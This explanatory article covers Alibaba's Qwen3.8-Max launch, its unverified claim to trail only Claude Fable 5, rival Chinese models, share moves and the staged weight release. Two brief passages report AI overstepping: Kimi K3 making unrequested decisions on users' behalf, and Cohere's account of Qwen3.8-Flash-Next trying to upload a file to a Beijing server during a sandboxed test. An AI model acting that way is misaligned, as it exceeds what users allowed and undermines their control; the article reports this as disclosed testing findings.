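# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and its claim to rank second only to Claude Fable 5

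## What Alibaba announced on 19 July 2026

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. It was made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, whose Qwen team announced it on the social network X on Sunday 19 July 2026, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. That day Alibaba offered only a test build, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, through its own subscriptions and coding tools. The finished Qwen3.8-Max went on sale on 3 August, and a text-only version for download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, came out on 12 August.

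The team said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and called it "one of the most powerful models available today". Feng reported in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5* (2026) for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the team described the model as "comparable to leading frontier AI models" and "second only to Fable 5". Claude Fable 5 is made by the American company Anthropic. The team also promised open weights "soon", which would let outsiders download the model and run it themselves.

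Alibaba offered no evidence for the ranking. SiliconANGLE noted the same day, in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the company had published no benchmark scores, active parameter count or model card, which usually describes a model and its test results. Alibaba also had not set a release date for the weights or published licence terms.

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies charge for use by the token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, can be a small share of the total. 董's *阿里新旗舰模型Qwen3.8预览*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, notes that many earlier Qwen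 models had this design. It also reports analysts' warning that the total of 2.4 trillion parameters doesn't show how much computation each token takes or what the model really costs to run. Alibaba didn't disclose the number of active parameters, 95 billion, until the August release, according to 华尔街见闻's *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色*.

### Qwen and its Max models

Qwen is the name of both a family of models and the Alibaba team that builds them. The first model appeared in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen. Alibaba has released many Qwen models with open weights, which anyone may download and run under each model's licence. SiliconANGLE credited this practice with winning Qwen one of the largest developer followings of any Chinese model family.

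"Max" is Alibaba's label for its top Qwen models. In April 2026 Alibaba billed a preview of Qwen3.6-Max as the most powerful Qwen model, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). Qwen3.7-Max took over that position in May, making the July preview the third Max model in about three months. The label had also come to mean a closed model, because Alibaba sold online access to the Max models without releasing their weights. Developers therefore had less reason to expect July's promise of open weights for a Max model than for any other part of the Qwen family.

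Qwen3.7-Max is the natural comparison, partly because Alibaba launched it so differently. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the post that introduced this "proprietary model designed for the agent era", gave scores on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and listed the conditions behind many of the scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Qwen3.7-Max averaged 69.7 over five runs on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, with a five-hour time limit.

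The notes to that score also name the harness, Terminus-2. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs the commands it issues and returns the results. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. For a group of tests on repairing software, the Qwen team used its own harness. For one of those tests, SWE-bench Pro, it also corrected tasks it considered faulty and reran the competing models on the corrected set. Alibaba built several of the other benchmarks itself. It disclosed all of these choices, though readers could object to any of them.

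The May post also included an example of agentic work, meaning long tasks with many steps. Alibaba Cloud's engineers gave Qwen3.7-Max some software for running language models and asked it to make the code faster on an Alibaba-designed chip that had not appeared in its training. The model worked alone for about 35 hours, made 1,158 tool calls and produced code that ran ten times as fast as the original. The engineers gave competing models the same job and reported their speedups, including 7.3 times for the Chinese model GLM 5.1 and 5.0 times for Kimi K2.6. Alibaba was still testing its own product on a task it had chosen, but outsiders could see what it had compared, whereas the July announcement included no comparison.

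Qwen3.7-Max, a text-only model, led the Chinese field in its day, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It ranked lower against American models, and SiliconANGLE found it "well down" the list on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers to the same request and their votes determine the rankings. Alibaba's July claim therefore implied a large rise in rank in two months.

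### Why Claude Fable 5 was the yardstick

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company said the model was more capable than any it had made generally available and state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried, with a lead over Anthropic's other models that grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Like Alibaba's claim, this was a developer's judgement of its own product, but it had some outside support, since Fable 5 ranked first on LMArena when Alibaba made its claim. Feng called Fable 5 Anthropic's most capable widely released model to date.

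Claude Fable 5 was also expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In June, Anthropic suspended access for everyone after the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. It restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks before Alibaba's announcement. Anthropic has since replaced the model, and sells Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable.

Anthropic also released Fable 5's underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, to a small group of security organisations. Counting Mythos 5 separately would put Qwen third at best, though Alibaba's phrase about models "available today" suggests that the team meant only generally available ones.

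Fable 5's safeguards are the other complication. When Anthropic's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A benchmark full of biology questions could trigger the filters far more often, and its score for Fable 5 would then partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

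### Four claims in one announcement

The announcement combined statements about size, rank, progress and openness, and they need different evidence.

Of Alibaba's claims, the model's size is the easiest to check and the least informative. Anyone can count the parameters once a company publishes the weights, but until then Alibaba was the only source for the figure of 2.4 trillion. Feng wrote that higher counts generally indicate stronger models, but a ranking by size would have put Qwen3.8 behind Kimi K3, a Chinese rival with 2.8 trillion parameters that had appeared three days earlier. The post put only Fable 5 ahead of Qwen3.8, so the team must have based its ranking on some other measure.

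Alibaba did not disclose the measure, the test or the list of models behind its claim that Qwen3.8 was "second only to Fable 5". Read strictly, the claim means that Qwen3.8 beat every other available model, including Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and the foreign competitors that 李 (2026) listed for that month in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Max预览版，编码能力仅次于Fable 5*, namely GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro. But the same sentence also called the model "comparable to leading frontier AI models", which is a much weaker claim, because a model can be comparable to the leaders and still lose to several of them.

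In Alibaba Cloud's own figures from May, which model leads depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in open-source software, Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.4 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 92.4 and Opus 91.3. An overall ranking therefore depends on which tests count and how heavily, and near the top of the field a different choice can easily change which model comes second.

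Reporters differed on what the model was second in. 李's headline and article for the Chinese technology site IT168 said it was second to Fable 5 in coding ability, while 董 reported the claim as one about overall ability worldwide. Neither reading follows from the English post as Feng quoted it, and the two would require different tests.

The Chinese announcement was more cautious than the English one. On its WeChat account, the Qwen team described the model as "可能是除了Fable 5外最强大的模型" ("*may be* the most powerful model apart from Fable 5"). 华尔街见闻's *Qwen3.8抢先体验！正式版即将发布并开源！* carried the text, and 王 (2026), in *千问Qwen3.8官宣！2.4T参数开源，直指Fable 5*, quoted the same words on 19 July. The English version, which was the one that spread worldwide, did not include "may". Perhaps the team was less sure than its post on X suggested, or perhaps two people wrote the announcements separately and nobody compared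 them.

Alibaba's more specific claim was that Qwen3.8 should outperform its previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, especially in coding and complex office work. Examples included full-stack development (building both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it) and data analysis. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* attributes this claim to the company, while 董 attributes it to Shuai Bai, a developer on the project, and presents it as his expectation. The claim is modest, since a new flagship is usually better than the last one, and nobody at Alibaba said how large the gain would be. Alibaba could also have supported this claim most easily, because the team had both models and a long table of scores for the older one, and needed only to add the new model's scores. SiliconANGLE remarked that no task-by-task comparison with Qwen3.7-Max had appeared.

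In July, Alibaba had only promised to release open weights "soon", without committing to a date. It could also call the model "open" while publishing only a reduced version, or attaching a licence that keeps some businesses from using it. The Decoder's headline already called Qwen3.8 an open-weight model, although nobody outside Alibaba could download it yet.

The WeChat text described the model as still improving from day to day, which complicated both the rank and the claim of progress. Results from testing the preview in July, good or bad, might not hold for the finished product. It was also unclear from the post on X whether the rank applied to the build that subscribers could use or to the model Alibaba expected to have a few weeks later.

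### The first reactions

The trade press noticed the missing evidence at once. In the Taiwanese technology paper DIGITIMES, the headline of Hsiao (2026), *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'*, continued "without the benchmarks to prove it". Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web's *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, "It has shown ..." Hsiao also saw the claim as a sign of how narrowly China's leading laboratories now measure themselves against the American frontier.

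In *Qwen3.8 Max*, Notebookcheck went through the gaps in the announcement and concluded that, unlike at earlier Qwen launches, nothing could be checked. It singled out the missing number of active parameters, which largely determines what a mixture-of-experts model costs to run. Notebookcheck was more interested than dismissive about the weights, since publishing them would break with Alibaba's habit of keeping its Max models closed. Private users would gain little directly, because 2.4 trillion parameters take up well over a terabyte even after heavy compression.

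These writers complained that evidence was missing, but none of them had shown that the ranking was wrong or had results of their own to challenge it. SiliconANGLE gave prospective buyers a fair summary: only Alibaba had compared the model with Fable 5, no independent leaderboard had yet scored it, and benchmarks and the promised weights would settle the question.

Shuai Bai, whom Constantin describes as the lead developer, wrote on X that Qwen3.8 was the team's first multimodal model with more than a trillion parameters, meaning that it takes in images, video and documents as well as text. Multimodal input was a change from Qwen3.7-Max, and anyone with access to the preview could confirm it by giving the model a picture. Bai also said that the model understood such material as well as leading proprietary systems or better, but again gave no scores.

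Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday 20 July, the first trading day after the post. Constantin, who reported the rise, did not establish how much of it was due to the model.

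## The competition among Chinese AI companies in July 2026

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had already compared its own model with Claude Fable 5 earlier that week. On Thursday 16 July 2026, three days before the Qwen team's post, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights. K3 was the model the industry was talking about when Alibaba claimed second place.

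Some reports put the interval at two days. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* dates K3 to 17 July. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of the model, dates both Moonshot's blog post and its launch message on X to 16 July. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the same date.

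Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after the model. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that the company had promised them by 27 July and published them that day. Until then, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's website, apps and paid API. So on 19 July nobody outside Moonshot and Alibaba could download K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, although *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) had already called K3 the largest open-weight model ever released. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba did not give a date for releasing its model's weights.

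### What Moonshot offered

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. It has 104 billion active parameters, close to Qwen3.8's 95 billion, so the two models need similar amounts of computation per token despite the difference in total size. K3 accepts text, images and video. Its context window, the most tokens it can process at once, is one million.

Moonshot AI claimed less for K3 than Alibaba did for Qwen3.8. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ranked it above the other models it had tested. Moonshot published a table of scores with notes on the harnesses, where it warned that Fable 5 had fallen back on another model in 35% of the tasks in one test of long coding jobs, which may have lowered its score. Moonshot also listed K3's weaknesses, including a tendency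 to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

Some press coverage went further than Moonshot had. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the company claimed K3 "substantially outperformed" Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had used those words about a single test of speeding up code for graphics processors. Readers could have thought that Moonshot had claimed second place for K3 before Alibaba claimed it for Qwen3.8.

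K3 still impressed developers, who preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or application) in votes on Arena, the comparison site also known as LMArena. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported this on the first day, but cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability. According to Gordon, many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reported that analysts spoke of another "DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose models set off a fall in technology shares in early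 2025.

Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions, Scientific American reported. Alibaba began selling its preview at almost the same time.

### What was at stake for Alibaba

Alibaba had kept its Max models closed since Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, while its Chinese competitors were making their best models freely available. According to Gordon, the lead among Chinese AI companies changed hands repeatedly in 2026, as DeepSeek unveiled V4 in April, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Moonshot followed with K3. Gordon does not include Alibaba in that sequence.

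In the week of K3's launch, Alibaba had none of the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. All five came from other Chinese companies, namely Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The ranking reflects use among developers, as Fortune (2026) noted. It leaves out customers who buy Qwen directly from Alibaba Cloud, so it is a poor guide to Alibaba's total sales, but it suggests that Alibaba was losing ground among the developers who had made Qwen popular.

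Open weights offered a way to win them back, though the usual commercial argument for them suits Moonshot better than Alibaba. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that a company short of chips can spread its model by letting others run it on their hardware, and still earn money from its own subscriptions and paid access. But Alibaba rents out computing power, so every rival host of a Qwen model could take business from its cloud, and it had more to lose than a start-up did by opening a Max model. Alibaba also had a political reason to promise openness that week, because President Xi Jinping called on the industry to "encourage open source" at the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July.

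Junyang Lin, the technical lead who had headed Alibaba's Qwen project since about 2022, announced on X on 4 March 2026 that he was stepping down. Several colleagues reportedly resigned around the same time. Lin was the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year, according to *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (Hall, 2026).

Accounts of Lin's reasons for leaving differ. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported disagreements over strategy and structure. Lin wanted pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to stay together with the later training that shapes its behaviour, and wanted the Qwen team to have more control over its computing infrastructure. An insider quoted in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) blamed Alibaba's practice of assigning different teams to the same important project.

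On 16 March, less than two weeks after Lin's post, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu announced a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, which he would lead. It combined the Tongyi Laboratory, which develops the Qwen models, with four other AI units to build AI work platforms for companies. In April Wu turned the laboratory into a business unit under Zhou Jingren, which CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) described as an upgrade.

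Some in the industry feared that Lin's departure would end Alibaba's open-source strategy, but the company reaffirmed it within days. According to Caixin, insiders credited the strategy to Zhou rather than to Lin alone. Zhou had been in charge of the models since April, so the July promise of open weights was less of a reversal than it might have seemed. However, Alibaba had released Qwen3.7-Max as a closed model in May under the same leadership.

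Alibaba also holds a 36% stake in its rival Moonshot, according to Webull, which dated the investment to a February 2024 funding round. Alibaba therefore stood to gain from K3's success even while its own models lost attention.

### The releases that followed

On 27 July, while Alibaba was still finishing its model, Moonshot released K3's weights, along with a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the size of the weights at 1.56 terabytes.

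DeepSeek came next, releasing the official version of V4-Flash on 31 July. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) noted that the release missed its mid-July target and did not include the more eagerly awaited V4-Pro. DeepSeek kept the model's architecture and improved its training. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the share of problems the model solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, rose from 61.8% in the preview version to 82.7%.

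V4-Flash competed more on price than on rank. The research firm Artificial Analysis found it by far the cheapest well-known model to run on its tests. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026) that many businesses do not need the industry's best model, only one that is good enough, affordable and accessible. A dispute over which model ranks second matters little to those businesses.

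Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two days after Alibaba released its weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws improved faster than Z.ai had expected. The company withheld the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

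By mid-August, three Chinese companies had each launched a flagship model without immediately releasing its weights. Moonshot published its weights 11 days after launch, Z.ai planned to wait two weeks, and Alibaba published nine days after releasing the finished product, or 24 days after the preview. Alibaba's delay was not unusual, although Z.ai gave a safety reason for its delay and Moonshot had announced a deadline.

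### The share-price moves

Alibaba's shares rose after the July preview of Qwen3.8 and after its August release, and news reports linked both rises to the model. The link is much weaker for the July rise than for the August one.

Alibaba's shares closed 3.7% higher in Hong Kong on Monday 20 July, after the intraday peak of 5.4% that Constantin reported. But The Standard's *HSI rises over 580 points to above 25000 mark* (2026) attributed the market's rise that day to share purchases by Chinese state investors. The Hang Seng Tech Index gained 2.79%, and Tencent, which had not announced a rival to Fable 5, gained 3.5%.

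Alibaba's shares had fallen by 4% on the previous trading day, Friday 17 July, after K3's launch, according to Quartz (2026), so Monday's rise did little more than reverse that loss. Two days after that rise, they fell by nearly 3%, as The Standard's *HSI closes below 25000 points weighed by Tencents 7pc decline* (2026) reported.

Investors reacted more clearly on Monday 3 August, when Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong to close at HK$125.2, while the tech index gained only 1% and AI-related shares fell around the world (RTHK, 2026). *Alibaba Stock Gains After Unveiling Powerful New AI Model* (Raghunath, 2026) reported a rise of more than 4% in New York. By then Alibaba had published scores and started selling the finished model. It had also opened a public test of QwenWork, an AI agent for companies that runs on Qwen3.8. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 4)* (2026) connected the rise with the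 launches of both the model and QwenWork. Investors may have cared more about a new product for business customers than about the model's place in a ranking.

| Date | Alibaba, Hong Kong close | Hang Seng Tech Index | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | +3.7% | +2.79% | State investors bought Chinese shares |
| 3 August | +7% | +1% | Alibaba launched QwenWork |

Neither move in Alibaba's share price is evidence of how good the model is. Investors were judging the company's future profits, most without having tested Qwen3.8, and the shares also move a lot for other reasons. On 8 July, before either K3 or the preview, they rose 12% as investors moved money into Hong Kong internet companies, according to Morningstar's *Hong Kong Stocks Rebound as Investors Rebalance Portfolios*. That was a bigger rise than on either Qwen3.8 date.

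### Was the preview an answer to K3?

Constantin wrote that Alibaba had "fired back" at K3, and Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, described the wider Chinese market as a tit-for-tat competition with a new model every week. This account is plausible because Alibaba posted on a Sunday, three days after K3's launch and the day before the Hong Kong exchange reopened. The model was still unfinished, and Alibaba had no scores or model card ready.

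The wording of Alibaba's claim also fits this explanation. Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8 behind only one model, after Moonshot had ranked K3 behind two. It also promised open weights for a Max model just after a competitor had won worldwide attention with the same promise. DeepSeek's update was due in mid-July, so if Alibaba had waited until its documents were ready, it might have had to share attention with another rival.

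Alibaba must have done most of the work on Qwen3.8-Max before Moonshot launched K3. No company trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in three days, and the finished version went on sale only 15 days after the preview, with the scores missing from the preview. At most, K3 affected when Alibaba announced the model and what it said about it.

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 July, offers another explanation for the timing. Alibaba showed the model there, and it had good reason to bring its newest model to China's main AI event whatever Moonshot did. Moonshot itself had launched K3 on the eve of the conference. Alibaba had also previewed an unfinished Max model in April, so a preview was not in itself a sign of panic.

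The missing documents are stronger evidence of haste, though the lack of a technical report proves little. Moonshot published its report only with the weights, so launching without one was normal even for a company that had prepared carefully. The lack of a table of scores suggests haste more strongly. Alibaba published one two weeks later, and if it had planned all along to call the model second in the world on 19 July, it would have had good reason to have at least a few results ready.

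Most likely, Alibaba had a nearly finished model and a conference at which to show it, and responded to K3 with a bolder claim than it was ready to support. This is a guess, because nobody at Alibaba has said when the company chose the date or wrote the sentence about Fable 5. Alibaba also has a large stake in Moonshot, so it may have known that K3 was coming. If so, it had more than three days to prepare a reply, and less excuse for presenting its model without scores.

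## From paid preview to open weights

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in steps over about six weeks, from the July preview to a retrained version of the hosted model on 2 September. It also released two smaller models during that time.

| Date (2026) | Release | How people got it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Token Plan, Qoder, QoderWork | Closed |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | API and Alibaba's own apps | Closed |
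| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Download | Open |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Download | Open |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash | API, with a related download | Open, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| 2 September | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | API and Alibaba's own apps | Closed |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | API and Alibaba's own apps | Closed |

### 19 July: a preview for subscribers

Alibaba offered the preview through three products. Token Plan is a subscription with monthly credits to spend on AI models, Qoder is a tool in which a model writes and edits software, and QoderWork is a version of Qoder for teams. SiliconANGLE reported that the price during the trial was 10% of the standard rate.

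Qoder charges credits for each request, with a multiplier that depends on the model. Under its preview terms, Qoder cut the multiplier for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview from 0.5 to 0.05, and to 0.01 between 22:00 and 08:00 Singapore time, which is night in China and the working day in California. Paying customers and new users on a 14-day trial with 300 credits got the discount automatically. Some Qoder features also used other models at full price, so the total cost of a task could fall by less than the advertised 90%.

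Nobody outside Alibaba could convert these credits into a price per token. CometAPI (2026), which sells access to many companies' models, noted on 20 July that Alibaba had not published one, and warned developers not to infer it from Qoder's credits or assume that the preview would keep its name. The rate on Qoder changed after 15 days, and eesel AI's *Qwen3.8-Max pricing* pointed out that a customer could not plan a year's budget around a rate that might change the next month.

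Subscribers could try the model on their own work, but they probably could not test it systematically, because a benchmark usually consists of hundreds of tasks sent by a script. The November 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the personal Token Plan allows only interactive use inside coding and agent tools. It forbids scripts and batch calls, and users who break this rule risk suspension. The July terms may have differed, but EvoLink, another seller of model access, also describes the preview as meant for "interactive Token Plan evaluation".

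In April, Alibaba offered an earlier model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, in the Qwen Studio app and through its API, which lets developers call the model from their own programs, as Alibaba Cloud announced at the time. Alibaba did not promise to release that model's weights, and QwenCloud's *Model releases* (2026) lists it as closed-source. For the Qwen3.8-Max preview in July, Alibaba promised the weights but restricted testing.

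### Why sell an unfinished model?

Alibaba has documented some of its reasons for running previews like this one. The rest are inference.

Usage data is an obvious benefit. Under the November terms of the personal Token Plan, Alibaba uses subscribers' prompts and the models' answers to improve its services and models. Subscribers who leave the plan stop supplying data, but Alibaba may keep using what it already has. For the team edition, by contrast, Alibaba Cloud promises in its *Overview* of the plan not to train models on customers' conversations. This doesn't prove that conversations from July went into the finished Qwen3.8-Max. Two weeks is a short time to collect data and train on it, so early use was probably more valuable for exposing faults. It may also have helped with the September version, which Alibaba trained further for coding and office work.

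Qoder said the night discount was meant to help customers make the most of "off-peak compute hours". This is believable because Alibaba was still discounting the finished model at night in November, when personal subscribers paid 60% less for Qwen3.8-Max between 22:00 and 08:00. Using hardware that would otherwise stand idle costs little extra, and customers who move their work to the night free capacity during the day.

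The preview also brought in some revenue, though probably not much from usage, which was billed at a tenth or a fiftieth of the normal rate. New subscriptions are a more likely source, because anyone who bought or upgraded a Qoder plan during the campaign got the discount. Alibaba has not published revenue figures for the preview.

Selling a preview also put Alibaba's model in the news before the documents were ready, though no one at Alibaba has described this as a purpose of the preview.

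Customers could try a very large model cheaply on their own code or documents, which can be more informative than somebody else's benchmark. But Qoder described the model as "still evolving", so it could change while they were using it. Qoder's promise of the same quality during discount hours meant only that discounted and full-price requests went to the same model, not that the model in the last week of July would be the one from 19 July.

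Results from the preview also can't be repeated, because by November both Token Plan editions listed Qwen3.8-Max but not the preview. If a developer found in July that the preview beat Claude Opus 4.8 at some task, or failed badly at it, nobody can now rerun the test on the same build.

### 3 August: general access and scores

Qoder switched from the preview to the finished model at 10:00 Singapore time on Monday 3 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a DeepLearning.AI article, dates the launch to 2 August, probably because it was still Sunday evening in America.

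Developers worldwide could now call Qwen3.8-Max from their own programs through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Other customers could use it in QwenWork. On Qoder, the multiplier went back up to 0.5 during the day and rose to 0.25 at night, which raised the daytime price tenfold and the night price 25-fold. To soften the increase, Qoder gave new users and existing subscribers 800 free calls, which it estimated would cover about 80 tasks. Anyone who bought an individual plan or a pack of extra credits received another 2,000 calls.

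General access mattered more for checking the July claims than anything Alibaba wrote that day, because testing companies could now run the model on their standard benchmarks, on the same terms as its competitors, without waiting for the weights. Alibaba also published its own scores and the number of active parameters.

The company's language became more modest at the same time. In its launch statement, Alibaba (2026) called Qwen3.8-Max the most powerful Qwen model to date and reported that it ranked fifth in Text Arena, LMArena's text ranking, but did not mention Fable 5. In July, Qoder had credited the preview with "world-leading comprehensive capability" in long, complex tasks, but in August it claimed only improvements over Qwen3.7-Max.

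Some of Alibaba's examples remained hard to verify. The company reported that the model had worked for 16 days on an agent framework called oh-my-cli. Alibaba published the code on GitHub, so outsiders could read and run it, but they could not confirm from it how much help the model had received.

Alibaba also changed the expected release of the weights from "soon" to "next week". Noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* noted that Alibaba had still not named the day or settled the licence, so companies that wanted to build on the weights did not yet know whether they would be allowed to.

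### 12 August: the download

The Qwen team published the weights on Wednesday 12 August, according to its release log on GitHub. It put them on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and on ModelScope, which it recommends to people who cannot reach Hugging Face. The download is free, but the custom licence places conditions on large businesses. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* acknowledges that few teams can serve a model of this size themselves. Most developers would benefit indirectly, through other companies that host the model and compete with Alibaba on price.

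Those hosts can also compete on privacy. A developer who does not want Alibaba to use their code for training can choose a provider that keeps no customer data, which was not possible while Alibaba was the only seller.

Outsiders who wanted to check the claims could now download the model, examine its design and repeat a test months later on the same unchanged copy, which neither the preview nor the API allowed.

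However, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B differs slightly from the product Alibaba sells. In the model card, Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as the "official version based on" the download, with additional features such as image input and built-in tools. The scores in the card are labelled Qwen3.8-Max. The download makes Alibaba's text scores much easier to check, but a lower score from an outside laboratory wouldn't by itself prove Alibaba's figure wrong. The difference could also come from the laboratory's setup or from something that only the hosted version has.

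By the time of DeepLearning.AI's article, Alibaba had not published a technical report or disclosed the model's training data or knowledge cutoff. This information cannot be read directly from the weights.

### Was 24 days "soon"?

Alibaba kept its July promise to release the weights "soon" by any ordinary standard. It also kept its more precise promise of 3 August, to release them the following week, when they came out on the 12th. Its record with Max models had given readers good reason to suspect in July that the weights would never come.

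The wait still mattered because Alibaba had made a claim about rank, and ranks go out of date quickly. The leaderboards that DeepLearning.AI quoted in August included Claude Opus 5, which was not among the rivals 李 had listed when Alibaba made its claim. By the time outsiders could run Qwen3.8 on their own machines, they were comparing it with a different set of rivals. A date like the one Moonshot gave for K3 would have helped developers decide whether to wait, but Alibaba gave its customers no specific date for the first 15 days.

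In July, Shuai Bai presented Qwen3.8 as a multimodal model, and Alibaba announced open weights without mentioning any exception. Alibaba published the weights on time, but they handle only text, which is less than a reader of the July posts would have expected.

### The smaller models and the September snapshot

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August. Its download includes all of the model's abilities, including working with images, and DeepLearning.AI judged it easily the most capable model that could run on a consumer's machine. It was the more useful of the two releases for a person with one good computer, but it cannot be used to test Alibaba's claim about the Max model.

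Qwen3.8-Flash came out on 26 August, and its hosted and downloadable versions also have different names and features. The model card reproduced in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* describes the hosted Flash as the official version based on the downloadable Flash-Next, with a longer default context window and built-in tools.

A later test of Flash-Next illustrates what outsiders can learn from open weights. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Cohere's account concerns a smaller model and does not show that Qwen3.8-Max behaves the same way. But an outside company can run this kind of test far more thoroughly when it controls the machine running the model.

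On 2 September Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, a snapshot (a fixed, dated version) of the hosted model. Alibaba had trained it further for coding and office tasks and offered it through its apps and API, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026).

Alibaba appears never to have released the September snapshot's weights. van Weelie (2026), in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision*, described it on release day as a hosted snapshot and "not another weights release", and there is no sign of a later download. Three weeks after releasing the weights of its best model, Alibaba was again selling a newer one that nobody else could run. Test results for the September snapshot don't automatically apply to the August download, or vice versa.

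Van Weelie saw a practical benefit in the dated name. A team can keep using qwen3.8-max-0902 and know which version it has, instead of relying on qwen3.8-max, whose behaviour might change. This solves one of the problems customers had with the July preview, at least while Alibaba keeps the snapshot available. The name does not help them decide whether to switch, since Alibaba's changelog described improvements in coding, agentic work and vision without a new table of scores.

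### Qwen4-Max and the return to closed weights

Alibaba also previewed its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. On 11 November it opened the preview to Token Plan subscribers and to users of the Qwen app, Qoder, QwenWork and Qwen Studio, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reported.

The terms were clearer than in July, when Alibaba chose to let the Qwen3.8 preview "evolve" while people paid for it. Four months later, Alibaba Cloud gave team subscribers an end date of 25 November and said it would make no changes during the preview. They paid as little as 20% of the standard rate, or 8% at night.

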